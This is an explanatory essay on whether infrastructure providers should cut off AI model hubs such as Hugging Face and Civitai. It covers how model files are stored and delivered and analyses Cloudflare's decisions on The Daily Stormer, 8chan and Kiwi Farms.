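# Should cloud, CDN and storage providers cut off distributors of AI models?

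## How a model file reaches a user, and what content neutrality means

A trained AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called a weight file. Anyone who has the file and suitable software can run the model on a private machine without the developer knowing. People upload and download weight files on sites called model hubs. Hugging Face is the largest general hub and had more than two million public repositories (project folders) when it published *Xet is on the Hub* (2025). Civitai is smaller and focuses on image-generating models. Many of its files are LoRAs, small add-on weight files that adapt a larger model to draw, for example, one art style or one real person.

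Both hubs rent much of their infrastructure. Infrastructure providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Cloudflare store, deliver, process or protect a site's content without running the site. A hub can take down a model that many people find harmful. If it refuses, a provider can end its service to the hub, which sometimes takes the whole hub offline. Whether the hub or its providers should decide that a model may not circulate is partly a technical question, because providers differ greatly in what content they can see and how narrowly they can block it.

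### One download from Hugging Face

Suppose a user clicks the download button for a large model. The browser first looks up the site's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The request then goes to CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers in many places that keep temporary copies of a site's files and send them to nearby users. Requests to Hugging Face's own domain also go through CloudFront. In the forum thread *Repository-specific HTTP 503 when downloading nomic-ai/CodeRankEmbed* (2026), a user posted technical details of download errors from CloudFront sites in Athens, Bucharest and Atlanta.

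Behind the CDN, Hugging Face checks that the user has permission and identifies the requested file. According to Hugging Face's *Xet* documentation, the repository contains only a small pointer file, while the weights themselves are in remote storage such as Amazon S3. S3 is object storage, a cloud service that keeps files and serves them on request.

So the hub replies with a redirect. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025) describes the next steps for an ordinary browser, which receives a presigned URL, a link whose cryptographic signature proves that the hub approved the request. The link leads to the Git LFS Bridge, a Hugging Face program behind a CDN. The Bridge collects the pieces of the file from S3, puts them together and returns the file.

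Xet, Hugging Face's newer storage system, stores a model in pieces. It cuts each upload into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and groups the new ones into 64-megabyte blocks. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the system stores each block once, under a hash (a short code computed from its contents), and skips chunks already stored from earlier uploads, including other people's. Up-to-date download software assembles the file on the user's own machine. It fetches the necessary parts of the blocks, decompresses them and joins them, and can then compare the file's hash with the expected one, as *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) describes.

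Hugging Face has been fairly open about which companies store and deliver its files. In an engineering post, Hugging Face (2024) reported that uploads went to an S3 bucket in Amazon's us-east-1 region, in Virginia, and that CloudFront served downloads from more than 400 locations. Its 2025 posts still list S3 as the permanent store. Google has since taken on part of the delivery. When large downloads stalled for some users on April 13, 2026, Hugging Face (2026) traced the fault to a Google Cloud region. A month earlier, when it announced a new storage product, Hugging Face (2026) named AWS and Google Cloud as its first partners for placing data close to customers' computers. It doesn't give each company's share of downloads or name its DNS provider in any of these posts.

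### Who carries Civitai's files

Civitai discloses less about its storage, which the public repository for its code lists only as "Cloudflare". In November 2023, a Civitai download link did redirect to R2, Cloudflare's object storage, with a signature valid for 24 hours. Civitai's domain also pointed to Cloudflare's network, so Cloudflare was both relaying the site's traffic and storing its files. There is no public information on whether R2 still holds every file in late 2026. Civitai's *CLI* page, the documentation for its download tool, says that most downloads require an account token but doesn't name a storage company.

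Civitai also rents computing power. Users can have the site train a LoRA for them, and some of that training runs on graphics processors rented from Runpod. Runpod puts the volume at more than 868,000 LoRAs a month.

### What each company can see and switch off

| Layer | What the company can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| The hub | Uploader, description, sample images, download counts | One file, one user's account, one country, or the whole site |
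| Object storage | The hub's account; the names, sizes and contents of stored objects | One object, or the hub's whole account |
| CDN and attack protection | Visitors' network addresses and, where it decrypts the traffic, the pages and files they request | One web address, one country, or the whole site |
| DNS | Which names people look up | The site's name, and so the whole site for most visitors |
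| Computing | The hub's account and the machines it rents | One machine, or the hub's whole account |

The hub has by far the most precise controls. In its transparency report for 2024, Civitai said it had removed 4,500 models because they broke its rules, drew complaints about a person's likeness, or were duplicates. It also banned 17,500 users. A hub can block a whole country too, as Civitai did in 2025 when it blocked visitors from the United Kingdom over the Online Safety Act.

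A storage company could delete a single object, but only if it knew which one, and nobody can tell what a model will draw just by reading the numbers in its weight file. The 2023 Civitai link contained the model's file name in plain text, so Cloudflare could have found the file from a complaint that named it. Amazon would have a harder time with Hugging Face's models because it stores them as blocks under hashed names, and one block may contain chunks that several unrelated models share. Amazon would probably need Hugging Face's records to locate a model, and deleting its blocks might break other people's files.

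Civitai publishes hashes of model files, and anyone can use one to look up the matching model. A provider with a list of banned hashes could recognise exact copies of whole files, but changing a single byte gives a file a different hash.

If a CDN refuses to deliver a file, the stored copy remains and the hub can send it by another route. An accident in July 2026 shows roughly how this looks to users. Hugging Face users began seeing "Access Denied" for public models, with no reason given, and the first to report it wondered whether an account lock was the cause. In the forum thread *"Access Denied" trying to download any model*, one participant described sending 72 requests for parts of the same public file. All 44 that ended at a Google Cloud delivery address succeeded and all 28 that ended at the Bridge failed, so the file was still available to anyone whose request took the working route.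 This was one outsider's test from one location, and it could not establish the cause.

Withdrawing protection against DDoS attacks (attempts to knock a site offline by flooding it with traffic) does not itself remove anything. The site stays up until somebody attacks it, which may be soon if it has determined enemies.

A hub takes longer to recover from losing its storage company than from losing any of the others, because it has to copy every file. By July 2025 Hugging Face had moved 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes) into Xet, at speeds that peaked around 300 gigabits per second. Copying that much at the peak speed without a pause would take a little over six days, so a hub that size with 24 hours' notice and no second copy would lose most of its files, at least for a time.

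### Why weight files depend on these services

Model files are very large by web standards. The Civitai file behind the 2023 link, an add-on for one manga artist's style, was 151 megabytes. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, comes to 131 gigabytes in 30 files. Hugging Face recommends keeping each file under 200 gigabytes but hosts a few at terabyte scale. In 2024, CloudFront did not accept files above 50 gigabytes, a limit that suits web pages and video but not model files of this size.

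Nearby copies speed up smaller files most. The benchmark *Xet-backed Buckets vs plain S3* timed downloads from Hugging Face's storage with and without a copy already in CloudFront. The copy raised the download speed of a 100-megabyte file from 65 to 141 megabytes per second but made no difference for a 50-gigabyte file.

Price matters more than speed. Many storage services charge an egress fee, a price for every gigabyte that leaves. Poly Haven, a site that gives away 3D graphics files, put the cost of sending 80 terabytes a month from S3 at about $4,000, in Poly Haven's *how we handle 80tb and 5m page views a month*. That is $50 a terabyte. Now suppose that 10,000 people download Llama 3 70B in one month:

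- Data sent: 10,000 × 131 gigabytes = 1,310 terabytes
- With an egress fee of $50 a terabyte: 1,310 × $50 = $65,500
- With no egress fee: $0

R2 belongs in the last line because Cloudflare charges no egress fee for it. The only costs are storing 131 gigabytes and handling the requests, which together come to a few dollars.

The $50 figure is one small customer's undated estimate, and Amazon gives large customers discounts, so it is reliable only as an order of magnitude. That is enough to explain Civitai's choice. Civitai's users downloaded 194 petabytes in 2024, in 291.4 million downloads averaging about 670 megabytes. At $50 a terabyte, that traffic would have cost $9.7 million. Civitai spent $488,000 on all hosting that year and took in about $2.1 million, about 80% of it from image and video generation on the site. Amazon would have had to cut its price by 95% for the egress fee alone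 to fit the hosting budget.

Others report the same pattern. In the forum thread *Cloudflare R2 For Model Distribution*, the maintainer of Argos Translate, a free translation program, described moving its models to R2 and sending 225 terabytes a month "basically for free". Cloudflare's marketing credits R2 with saving Prisma, a maker of database software, 98% of its distribution costs. In a press release, Cloudflare (2023) quoted the head of AI at the image generator Leonardo.ai, who called data-transfer costs at earlier providers "a near existential crisis". Vendors pick their happiest customers for marketing, but the arithmetic supports the same conclusion.

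This gives Cloudflare more leverage over a hub like Civitai than its technical role would suggest. Many companies sell storage, but a small hub could afford fewer of them at 194 petabytes a year, and some of the cheap arrangements depend on Cloudflare. Backblaze, for instance, waives its download fee when the customer delivers the files through Cloudflare's CDN. Poly Haven kept its bill under $400 a month by serving its files through Cloudflare.

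### Content neutrality

Content neutrality is a provider's policy of serving customers regardless of what lawful content they publish. A neutral storage company keeps a hub's files even if its staff find them repugnant, and leaves the decision to remove them to the hub, the courts and the legislature. The policy is voluntary, so a company can abandon it or apply it to only some products. Cloudflare, for example, treats content it stores more strictly than content it only relays.

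Content neutrality is different from net neutrality, the principle that companies selling internet access must treat all traffic alike. Net neutrality is law in the European Union. It bars a user's broadband company from slowing down Civitai, but it does not oblige Amazon or Cloudflare to keep Civitai as a customer.

People also confuse neutrality with legal immunity, which determines whether a court can hold a provider liable for what its customers publish. A provider can have immunity and still drop customers it dislikes, or stay neutral without immunity and accept the legal risk.

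A neutral provider still has rules. Because the definition is limited to what is lawful, a neutral company still removes child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and whatever else the law forbids. It can also drop customers who fail to pay or who attack other networks. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, even those that only rent out servers, to accept reports of illegal content. In Advanced Hosting's *DSA Transparency Report 2024* (2025), two firms that rent out servers and cloud capacity describe how they handle abuse and illegal material.

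The hard cases are therefore models that a hub has decided to carry and that are lawful, or whose legality no court has tested. A neutral provider defers to the hub's decision, while any other provider has to make its own, usually with less information than the hub had. If it objects to a model, it may have few options between asking the hub to remove it and cutting off the whole hub. Amazon would probably be in this position with Hugging Face, which has two million repositories.

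## Cloudflare drops The Daily Stormer (2017) and 8chan (2019)

For almost seven years Cloudflare left judgments about content to its customers and the courts. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, defended the policy after a technology magazine asked why the company served a site the magazine considered dangerous (Cloudflare, 2013). "A website is speech. It is not a bomb," he wrote. Cloudflare did not host the site, so dropping it would leave the material online, only slower and easier to attack. He also thought it would be "creepy" for the company to inspect what passed through its network. He would obey a valid court order, but without one he would not drop even a hacker who had broken into his email and described the attack on a site that used Cloudflare.

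Cloudflare broke with this policy when it dropped The Daily Stormer in 2017 and 8chan in 2019. It provided both sites with a pass-through service, which relays and protects content that another company hosts.

### The Daily Stormer, August 2017

The Daily Stormer was an American neo-Nazi news and commentary site run by its owner, Andrew Anglin. In May 2017 ProPublica reported that Cloudflare gave racist sites, including The Daily Stormer, the details of people who complained about them. Anglin had publicly promised "revenge" on such people, and some suffered long harassment. Cloudflare's general counsel, Doug Kramer, defended the practice, saying that people have a right to face their accusers. The company then began to accept anonymous complaints, but Prince still held that judging content was not its role.

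On August 12, 2017, white supremacists gathered in Charlottesville, Virginia, for the "Unite the Right" rally, which The Daily Stormer had helped to organise. A man drove a car into counter-protesters, killing Heather Heyer, who was 32, and injuring 19 other people. Anglin published an article that insulted Heyer and celebrated her death. The site then lost one provider after another:

- **August 13:** GoDaddy, the site's registrar (the company that registers a domain name), gave it 24 hours to leave.
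- **August 14:** The site moved its registration to Google, which cancelled it the same day. Fortune's *Google, GoDaddy Dump Web Domain of Neo-Nazi Site Daily Stormer* (2017) put the two revocations less than 24 hours apart.
- **August 15:** The site moved to the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. It also registered a Russian address, and Meduza's *Booted from GoDaddy and Google, American neo-Nazi website The Daily Stormer* (2017) noted that Cloudflare was still masking the location of its servers.
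- **August 16:** Cloudflare ended its service.
- **August 18:** The site came back through Namecheap, another registrar, which dropped it within hours, according to SiliconANGLE (2017).
- **August 24:** It reappeared under a new name at the hosting company DreamHost. Attackers flooded DreamHost's DNS servers within hours and disrupted other customers, as IBTimes UK's *DreamHost hit by powerful DDoS attack after briefly hosting neo-Nazi website* described.

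Companies further from the website left too. Informed Comment (2017) listed the email service SendGrid, the business-software company Zoho and the chat service Discord.

GoDaddy had previously answered critics by saying that free speech protects tasteless content. According to a timeline in National Journal (2017), it now said the site's content could incite more violence. GoDaddy did not need a court to agree with this. Its contract gave it "sole discretion" to decide what encourages hate crimes, according to a legal analysis for Verdict (2017). Google's rules barred content whose primary purpose is to attack a protected group. Both companies were acting within their contracts.

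Cloudflare kept serving The Daily Stormer a little longer. In a statement to Quartz and other outlets, it declined to discuss any particular customer, said it found some of the sites on its network repugnant, and repeated the 2013 argument that terminating a customer would not remove anything from the internet. Quartz replied that this understated Cloudflare's importance, because The Daily Stormer could choose among many hosting companies but only a few networks were large enough to absorb a serious DDoS attack. That is a fair point about a site made mostly of text, which its owner can copy to a new host in minutes. A model hub has far larger files, so losing its storage would hurt it more than losing its DDoS protection.

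### Prince's two explanations

Prince explained the decision publicly on the day of the termination, in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*. He wrote that Cloudflare had stopped relaying the site's traffic, stopped answering DNS requests for its names and taken steps to keep it from signing up again. The site's team had claimed that Cloudflare's staff secretly supported their ideology. Prince called this claim the tipping point and wrote that Cloudflare could not stay neutral after it.

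In an email to staff about dropping The Daily Stormer, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the decision arbitrary and said it differed from what he had discussed with his senior team the day before. He wrote that he had woken up in a bad mood, decided to remove the site, told the lawyers and had another team switch off the service. "No one should have that power," he added. Gizmodo obtained the email, and the London Internet Exchange (LINX) quoted it at length in *Cloudflare critiques own decision not to serve Daily Stormer*.

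The two accounts are compatible, but neither is based on the article about Heyer or on harm to anyone. The public reason concerns Cloudflare's reputation, so another neo-Nazi site could have published the same articles and kept its protection, as long as its staff never claimed that Cloudflare was on their side.

In most of the public post, Prince argues against what he had just done. He wrote that attacks had grown so large that anyone who published something unpopular needed a giant network to protect their site. Few companies owned such a network, and Cloudflare alone handled about 10% of internet requests. Without an agreed framework, those few companies would largely determine what could be online. Hackers had been the first to ask Cloudflare to drop The Daily Stormer, so that they could knock it offline. They took the site down as soon as the protection ended, according to Business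 Insider's *Cloudflare CEO*. Prince believed Cloudflare had given vigilantes the final decision.

He wanted due process instead, by which he meant that people should know a system's rules before they take part in it, and that decisions should be public and not arbitrary. He thought that legislators, courts and law enforcement had the legitimacy to restrict content and that companies did not. His own decision did not meet this standard, as he acknowledged.

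Cloudflare had stated in its transparency reports since 2013 that it had never terminated a customer because of political pressure. Prince wrote that the company would now find it a little harder to refuse a government that wanted a site removed.

Axios' *Why Cloudflare's CEO took down The Daily Stormer* (2017) reported that some people attacked Prince for acting as a gatekeeper while others praised him for removing neo-Nazi content.

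The Daily Stormer found a lasting replacement in BitMitigate, a small protection company that advertised its commitment to free speech. Prince later described a "brief interruption" and noted that the site's operators boasted of more readers than ever. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks American hate groups, reported outages lasting hours or days, and quoted a post from Anglin's account saying that about 90% of the world could not reach the site (SPLC, 2019). The site survived but became less reliable, judging by Anglin's own admission, which is better evidence than a boast about readership.

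### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, called the actions of GoDaddy, Google and Cloudflare dangerous. In the extract in the Benton Institute's *Fighting Neo-Nazis and the Future of Free Expression*, the EFF began by agreeing with Prince's own remark about power. It argued mainly that others would soon turn any tactic used against neo-Nazis on people whose views the tactic's supporters share. It cited campaigns to label Black Lives Matter a hate group and efforts to silence the NAACP, the Black civil-rights organisation, in the civil rights era. IBTimes UK's *Tech firms warned removing neo-Nazi websites is a 'dangerous' move* reported that the EFF also asked domain-name companies to firmly resist such removals.

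In a follow-up, EFF staff listed cases from the previous decade in which people complained to an "upstream" company, one that supplies a website or its host, rather than to the site's owner. Two of them are closely relevant to model hubs. Microsoft objected to a single document on Cryptome, a large document archive. The hosting company, Network Solutions, had no technical way to remove just that document, so it took down the whole site. The site returned only after a public outcry made Microsoft withdraw its complaint. The US Chamber of Commerce complained about a parody site by the activist group The Yes Men. When the site's host refused to remove it, the internet provider Hurricane Electric cut off the host, which also took hundreds of unrelated websites offline.

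The cases the EFF listed are good evidence that upstream companies lack precise tools and tend to give way to whoever pushes hardest, which in these cases was usually a large corporation with lawyers. They are weaker evidence for the claim about precedent. All of them happened before August 2017, so the tactic was in use against activists well before anyone tried it on The Daily Stormer. Most also began with a legal complaint or threat, whereas Cloudflare acted on its chief executive's own judgment. The EFF did not ask every company to carry everything, but it recommended that hosts that enforce content rules have procedures for catching mistakes. Prince did not describe giving The Daily Stormer a warning or a chance to appeal.

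An analysis for Brookings argued that infrastructure companies have no neutral starting point, because keeping a website up is as much a content decision as taking it down. That seems right once a company knows what a customer publishes, as Cloudflare did by May 2017, but it does not help the company choose which customers to drop.

### 8chan, August 2019

Cloudflare spent the next year and a half looking for a better policy. It consulted hundreds of experts and organisations, then published its conclusions in *Unpacking the Stack and Addressing Complaints about Content* (February 2019). It argued that search engines and social networks should moderate content and explain how they do it, because selecting content is their business, but that companies supplying basic infrastructure should be content-neutral. For infrastructure companies, it wrote, due process has to mean that outsiders set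 the rules and judge the cases. It rejected an internal review board of the kind Facebook was building, because a company can change its own terms at any time.

The policy lasted less than six months. 8chan was an online forum that its operators barely moderated. The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 announced the attack there beforehand. The following month, the suspect in a synagogue shooting in Poway, California, posted an open letter on the forum. On August 3 a gunman killed 20 people, by the count at the time, at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. He appeared to have posted a statement on 8chan just beforehand that referred to Christchurch.

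8chan's suppliers immediately came under pressure. Keegan Hankes, a researcher at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Fortune (2019) that mainstream companies had "full responsibility" to get such content off their systems. On the evening of Sunday, August 4, Prince announced that Cloudflare would stop serving 8chan at midnight Pacific Time. Bloomberg reported the decision under the headline *‘Cesspool of Hate:’ Internet Firm Cloudflare Drops 8chan* (Savov, 2019), which quoted Prince's description of the forum.

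This time Prince offered a standard. He wrote in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that Cloudflare reluctantly tolerates content it finds reprehensible but draws the line at platforms that "directly inspire tragic events and are lawless by design". He called 8chan lawless because its operators had built a place without rules and left it that way after people died, though he conceded that their refusal to moderate may not have broken the letter of the law.

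The standard therefore requires both a demonstrated link between the customer and serious harm, and a deliberate refusal by the customer to moderate. Cloudflare's 2017 reason for dropping The Daily Stormer included neither condition and was based on what the site had said about Cloudflare.

Prince kept a presumption in favour of customers that run their own platforms. He wrote that they could not set their own policies if Cloudflare's rules were stricter than theirs. That argument fits a model hub well. Civitai removes models and bans users, so it would be hard to call it lawless by design, whatever one thinks of the models it keeps. A hub that refused to remove anything would be more like 8chan, but somebody would still have to connect its files to a tragedy.

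### How 8chan lost its other providers and came back

Prince expected dropping 8chan to achieve little. The Daily Stormer had quickly come back online through a competitor, and he had "little doubt" that 8chan would do the same.

8chan at first came back online by moving to BitMitigate, the company that had taken in The Daily Stormer. By then BitMitigate belonged to Epik, a registrar known for accepting customers that others refused, and Epik rented servers from Voxility. Voxility cut off those servers on August 5, according to the blog round-up *Cloudflare and Voxility Ban 8Chan* (2019). 8chan went down again, and so did The Daily Stormer for a time, because it used the same equipment. Epik then decided against hosting 8chan.

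The forum stayed off the ordinary web for about three months. It returned as 8kun in early November 2019, protected by VanwaTech, a new company run by BitMitigate's founder.

Prince correctly predicted that 8chan would come back, but he was wrong about how soon. Cloudflare's withdrawal alone kept the forum offline for roughly a day. The long absence began when a company two steps further down the supply chain, which had no contract with 8chan, switched off the machines that Cloudflare's replacement relied on. It lasted because few other companies would take the forum on. A single provider's decision can look futile when competitors are willing to step in, and much more effective when most of them refuse at the same time. But such a loose collective boycott is harder to reconcile with due process than one company's choice, because nobody in particular is responsible for the result.

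### Whether one rule covers both decisions

In the 8chan post, Prince tried to bring the two cases together, calling both sites "lawless platforms" and suggesting that the law might need new remedies for platforms that ignore or thwart it. Yet he wrote that the hard part was defining a policy Cloudflare could enforce consistently from then on, which suggests he did not think he had one. The table tests possible policies.

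| Possible rule | The Daily Stormer | 8chan | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop sites that break the law | Prince cited no illegality | He conceded there may have been none | Would have kept both sites |
| Drop customers who claim Cloudflare shares their views | Yes | No such claim in Prince's reasons | Covers only 2017 |
| Drop platforms that refuse to moderate and inspire killings | Poor fit | Yes | Covers only 2019 |
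| Drop sites Cloudflare finds reprehensible | Yes | Yes | Also covers many customers it kept |
| Drop a site when a killing makes it notorious | Yes | Yes, after the third attack | Depends on publicity |

The "lawless" standard fits The Daily Stormer badly because Anglin himself, rather than an anonymous user, published the offending article, so better moderation would hardly have helped. Prince also offered no evidence that the site had inspired the Charlottesville driver. The outrage was over its celebration of a death that had already happened. The best case for calling the site lawless is Anglin's threat of revenge on people who reported it, but Prince did not rely on that in 2017 or 2019.

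Even for 8chan, the rule does not explain why Cloudflare terminated service when it did. After Poway, Prince could already have cited two attacks whose suspects had used the forum, and a refusal to moderate that dated back further. Yet Cloudflare kept serving the site for another three months. Perhaps only a third attack removed the doubt, but no customer could have worked out that threshold beforehand.

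The last two rows of the table cover both decisions. The fourth is too broad, since Prince says Cloudflare tolerates reprehensible content. The fifth predicts Cloudflare's behaviour best, and it is close to the EFF's warning about companies that respond to wherever the pressure is greatest. Cloudflare could have published the "lawless" standard in advance, which would have given 8chan some warning. No rule narrow enough to guide customers would have led to both terminations.

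In December 2019, Cloudflare more or less acknowledged the role of pressure. After 2017 it had left its promise about political pressure in its transparency reports, with an asterisk that pointed to the Daily Stormer debate, but now it removed the promise. Cloudflare's *First Half 2019 Transparency Report and an Update on a Warrant Canary* (2019) explains that the company could have argued that dropping 8chan was not a response to political pressure, but that this "seems wrong". Cloudflare promised to report any later termination that people could see as a response to such pressure. It also restated its reason for dropping 8chan as the site's failure to moderate, and wrote that infrastructure companies may have to act if governments do not.

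*Cloudflare Removes Warrant Canary*, an article on Mike Masnick's site Techdirt, called the change probably the right decision and praised the openness, but was undecided about the underlying question.

### The claim about authoritarian governments

In August 2022, Prince and Starzak wrote in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that both terminations had led to a "dramatic increase" in attempts by authoritarian governments to have Cloudflare stop protecting human rights organisations. Prince had predicted such pressure in 2017. The governments often quoted Cloudflare's own justifications back to it. Prince and Starzak gave this as one reason Cloudflare should not hold the power to end security services over content. They published the post during a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum Kiwi Farms (Fortune, 2022).

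If true, the claim is probably the best evidence that dropping a hateful site harms other people. But Prince and Starzak named no government or organisation, did not say how many requests Cloudflare received before or after the terminations, and reproduced none of the letters.

The earlier record partly supports the 2022 claim. Shortly after the 2017 decision, Prince told Business Insider that Cloudflare was under continuous pressure to restrict human rights groups critical of the Chinese government, and that it faced similar demands over LGBT organisations in the Middle East. His account makes it believable that such requests existed, but it also means they were common before The Daily Stormer could have served as a precedent, so the claim depends entirely on the increase and the quotations. New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017) reports that by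 November 2017 Prince was acknowledging a rise in takedown requests since August. However, anyone can send a takedown request, and a famous termination would encourage ordinary complainants too.

Cloudflare's publications from the period add little. Its February 2019 review discussed the aftermath of the Daily Stormer decision at length but did not mention requests from authoritarian governments. Its *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2018 explained how the company handles government demands to block content but gave no count of them. The report does list some foreign requests by country (two from Poland, two from Portugal and five from Sweden), but those were for customer data, not for ending service.

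Cloudflare also grew a lot. It handled about 10% of internet requests in 2017, and by 2022 more than 20% of the web used its security services. These measures are not quite the same, but a network that size would attract more government demands even if it had never dropped The Daily Stormer.

The mechanism is plausible. A company that acts only on legal orders can give every government the same answer, and Cloudflare could no longer do that once it had acted on its own judgment. Prince and Starzak wrote that it had a similar problem in court, where each use of discretion weakened its case against orders to block sites worldwide. Even so, they wrote of governments "attempting" to have groups removed and reported no case in which Cloudflare gave in. Cloudflare knows better than anyone what these governments asked for, but in August 2022 it also had a strong interest in the conclusion. It could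 have let outsiders check by publishing the number of requests in each half-year and a few of the letters, with the groups' names blacked out.

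## Cloudflare blocks Kiwi Farms (2022)

Cloudflare blocked the forum Kiwi Farms three days after Prince and Starzak had argued against doing so. Joshua Moon started the site nearly ten years earlier as a wiki for harassing one transgender woman. Its users later harassed many other people, often because they were transgender or autistic. Fortune's *Anti-trans stalkers on harassment site Kiwi Farms got so bad* (2022) describes how users published victims' addresses and phone numbers (doxxing), targeted their jobs and families, and made false emergency calls that sent armed police to their homes (swatting). Some victims died by suicide.

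Mastercard, Visa and PayPal had already dropped the forum in 2016. DreamHost ended the forum's domain registration in 2021, after the suicide of a software developer whom users had harassed, but gave Moon 14 days to find another registrar. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) found that none of these withdrawals reduced activity on the forum.

### From the swatting to the block

On August 5, 2022, police arrived with a search warrant at the home of Clara Sorrenti, a transgender Canadian who streams video under the name Keffals. City councillors had received a threatening email that used her former name. Police held her for eleven hours and released her without charge, according to CJR's *Cloudflare, Kiwi Farms, and the challenges of deplatforming* (2022), and nobody had identified the email's sender a month later. Sorrenti left for Europe, where her harassers found her in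 Belfast.

On August 22 she began a Twitter campaign, #DropKiwiFarms, to make Cloudflare stop protecting the forum from DDoS attacks. In Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong*, the journalist Casey Newton quoted Alex Stamos, the director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who predicted that a person linked to the forum would eventually kill someone and that Cloudflare's business customers would then leave.

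Cloudflare responded on August 31 with the post by Prince and Alissa Starzak, its head of public policy. The post did not name Kiwi Farms. The campaign called this response "inadequate, inconsistent and an abdication of their moral responsibility", according to Gizmodo Australia (2022). On September 3 Cloudflare blocked the forum.

### The case against ending security services

Prince and Starzak limited their argument to security services and accepted that Cloudflare should remove some of the content it hosts. A site that loses its protection stays up until somebody attacks it, so asking Cloudflare to end protection is in effect asking it to let attackers through. They compared withdrawing protection to a fire department ignoring fires in the homes of people with bad characters, and argued that the practice would mostly hurt vulnerable groups in the long run.

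Newton replied that Cloudflare did more for Kiwi Farms than protect it from attacks. It also made the site faster by storing copies around the world, and it hid the identity of the site's hosting company. Hiding the host fits badly with Cloudflare's principle that the organisations closest to content should judge it, because people with a complaint may not be able to find those organisations. This probably mattered little for Kiwi Farms, because reporters had identified VegasNAP of Las Vegas as the company behind the forum's internet connection before the block. VegasNAP told them that it did not disclose information about clients.

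Prince and Starzak also compared Cloudflare to a telephone company, which does not cut off a customer for saying racist things. They thought security services "most closely resemble Internet utilities". But American law requires telephone companies, as common carriers, to serve the public, whereas Cloudflare may refuse anyone. Mike Masnick, who was otherwise sympathetic to the post, thought Cloudflare was too quick to call itself a utility. In Techdirt's *Everyone’s Mad At Cloudflare; Is There Room For Principled Takes On Moderation?*, he pointed out that the claim seems to imply a duty to carry every customer. The EFF wants internet access providers to be neutral but called DDoS protection a harder case, because a site can appear online without it and a skilled operator can build a substitute.

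The argument about legitimacy, which Prince had already made in 2017, does not depend on either comparison. The post again said that restricting harmful content was a job for legislators. Newton agreed that companies far from the content should be reluctant to intervene, but noted that the policy conveniently let Cloudflare serve as many customers as possible and stay out of political fights. That convenience is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not make the argument wrong.

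The last step was to rely on legal process. Cloudflare would end security services for content that is illegal in the United States, such as CSAM, and would generally follow a foreign court's order within that court's country. Otherwise it would be guided by "legal process, not popular opinion". The weakest part of the case is the assumption that courts and police can deal with a site like Kiwi Farms. Masnick wrote that many victims had gone to the police and been told that nothing could be done. In Techdirt's *Further Thoughts On Cloudflare And Infrastructure Moderation*, he added that a government shutdown of the forum would in most cases raise serious problems under the First Amendment, the US constitution's free-speech guarantee. Moon had also publicly denounced swatting, which made him hard to prosecute for what his users did. American police could pursue individual users but were unlikely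 ever to obtain an order against the whole forum, so waiting for legal process probably meant that Cloudflare would keep Kiwi Farms as a customer indefinitely.

Following the law does not always protect vulnerable groups either. In 2018 Cloudflare refused service to Switter, a site where sex workers could connect with and vet clients. Cloudflare said it did so because it was trying to understand a new American law against sex trafficking. The EFF noted that Cloudflare and the technology press wrote far less about that decision.

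### Whether the block was an exception

Visitors to Kiwi Farms now saw a Cloudflare notice instead of the forum. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince wrote that specific threats had escalated over the previous 48 hours into an "unprecedented emergency and immediate threat to human life". Cloudflare had been reporting posts to police in several jurisdictions for two weeks, but the danger was growing faster than the police were responding. He said the policy of August 31 still applied and warned against treating the block as a precedent. He also wrote that waiting for legal process would have been appropriate with The Daily Stormer and 8chan, withdrawing his support for both earlier terminations.

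A policy of deferring to the courts can have an exception for cases where someone may die before a court acts, but Prince and Starzak had not mentioned one. They had written that the earlier terminations did not mean "that we will ever do it again". Kiwi Farms therefore could not have known about the exception. The reason Prince gave for blocking the site also differed from those he had given for the terminations in 2017 and 2019.

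Outsiders also had no way to check whether the exception applied. Prince did not publish the threats or describe them in detail. Masnick doubted that they were new, since the forum's users regularly made threats that could endanger lives. Moon complained that he had received only a vague suspension notice and heard nothing from the police, according to Axios' *Cloudflare drops service for harassment site Kiwi Farms* (2022). His complaint is weak evidence that there was no emergency, because police investigating individual users would have no particular reason to tell him, but it suggests that Cloudflare again gave a customer no chance to respond.

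An emergency measure should also end when the emergency does. Prince set no date or condition for lifting the block, and the forum was still operating without Cloudflare in November 2025. Moon may never have asked to come back, but a threat that grew over 48 hours can justify a temporary suspension much more easily than a permanent one.

Prince denied that Cloudflare had acted "directly because of the pressure campaign", but he wrote that the campaign had made the forum's users feel attacked and become more aggressive, which created the emergency. If Cloudflare acts only in emergencies, campaigners may have a reason to provoke one, though there is no evidence that Sorrenti tried to. Prince was also not confident that the block would make anyone safer, because he feared it might "fan the flames".

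The block is best understood as an exception to the August 31 policy, but it refutes one of the arguments for that policy, which assumed that legal process would be adequate. Prince more or less conceded this when he called for a mechanism that would let providers and legal authorities act together quickly in an emergency, and wrote that none existed. Prince and Starzak's other arguments, about fire departments, telephones and legitimacy, applied just as much on September 3.

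Vu and colleagues report that the block also accidentally cut off a neo-Nazi group in New Zealand that used the same hosting company as Kiwi Farms.

### Critics who wanted more, and critics who wanted less

Masnick thought Cloudflare made the right decision too late. In his follow-up, he accepted that it should have published its principles long before the campaign, because in the middle of it they looked like an excuse for doing nothing.

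Newton thought the emergency standard itself was wrong. He described a tactic called stochastic terrorism, in which people dehumanise a group for years without explicitly calling for violence, confident that somebody will eventually commit it. A provider that waits for a specific threat will always act late against such a site. He wanted companies to recognise much earlier when a group is organising harassment. Under that standard Cloudflare would have dropped Kiwi Farms years before, but its staff would have had to judge a whole community from its pattern of speech, which requires even more discretion than Prince used.

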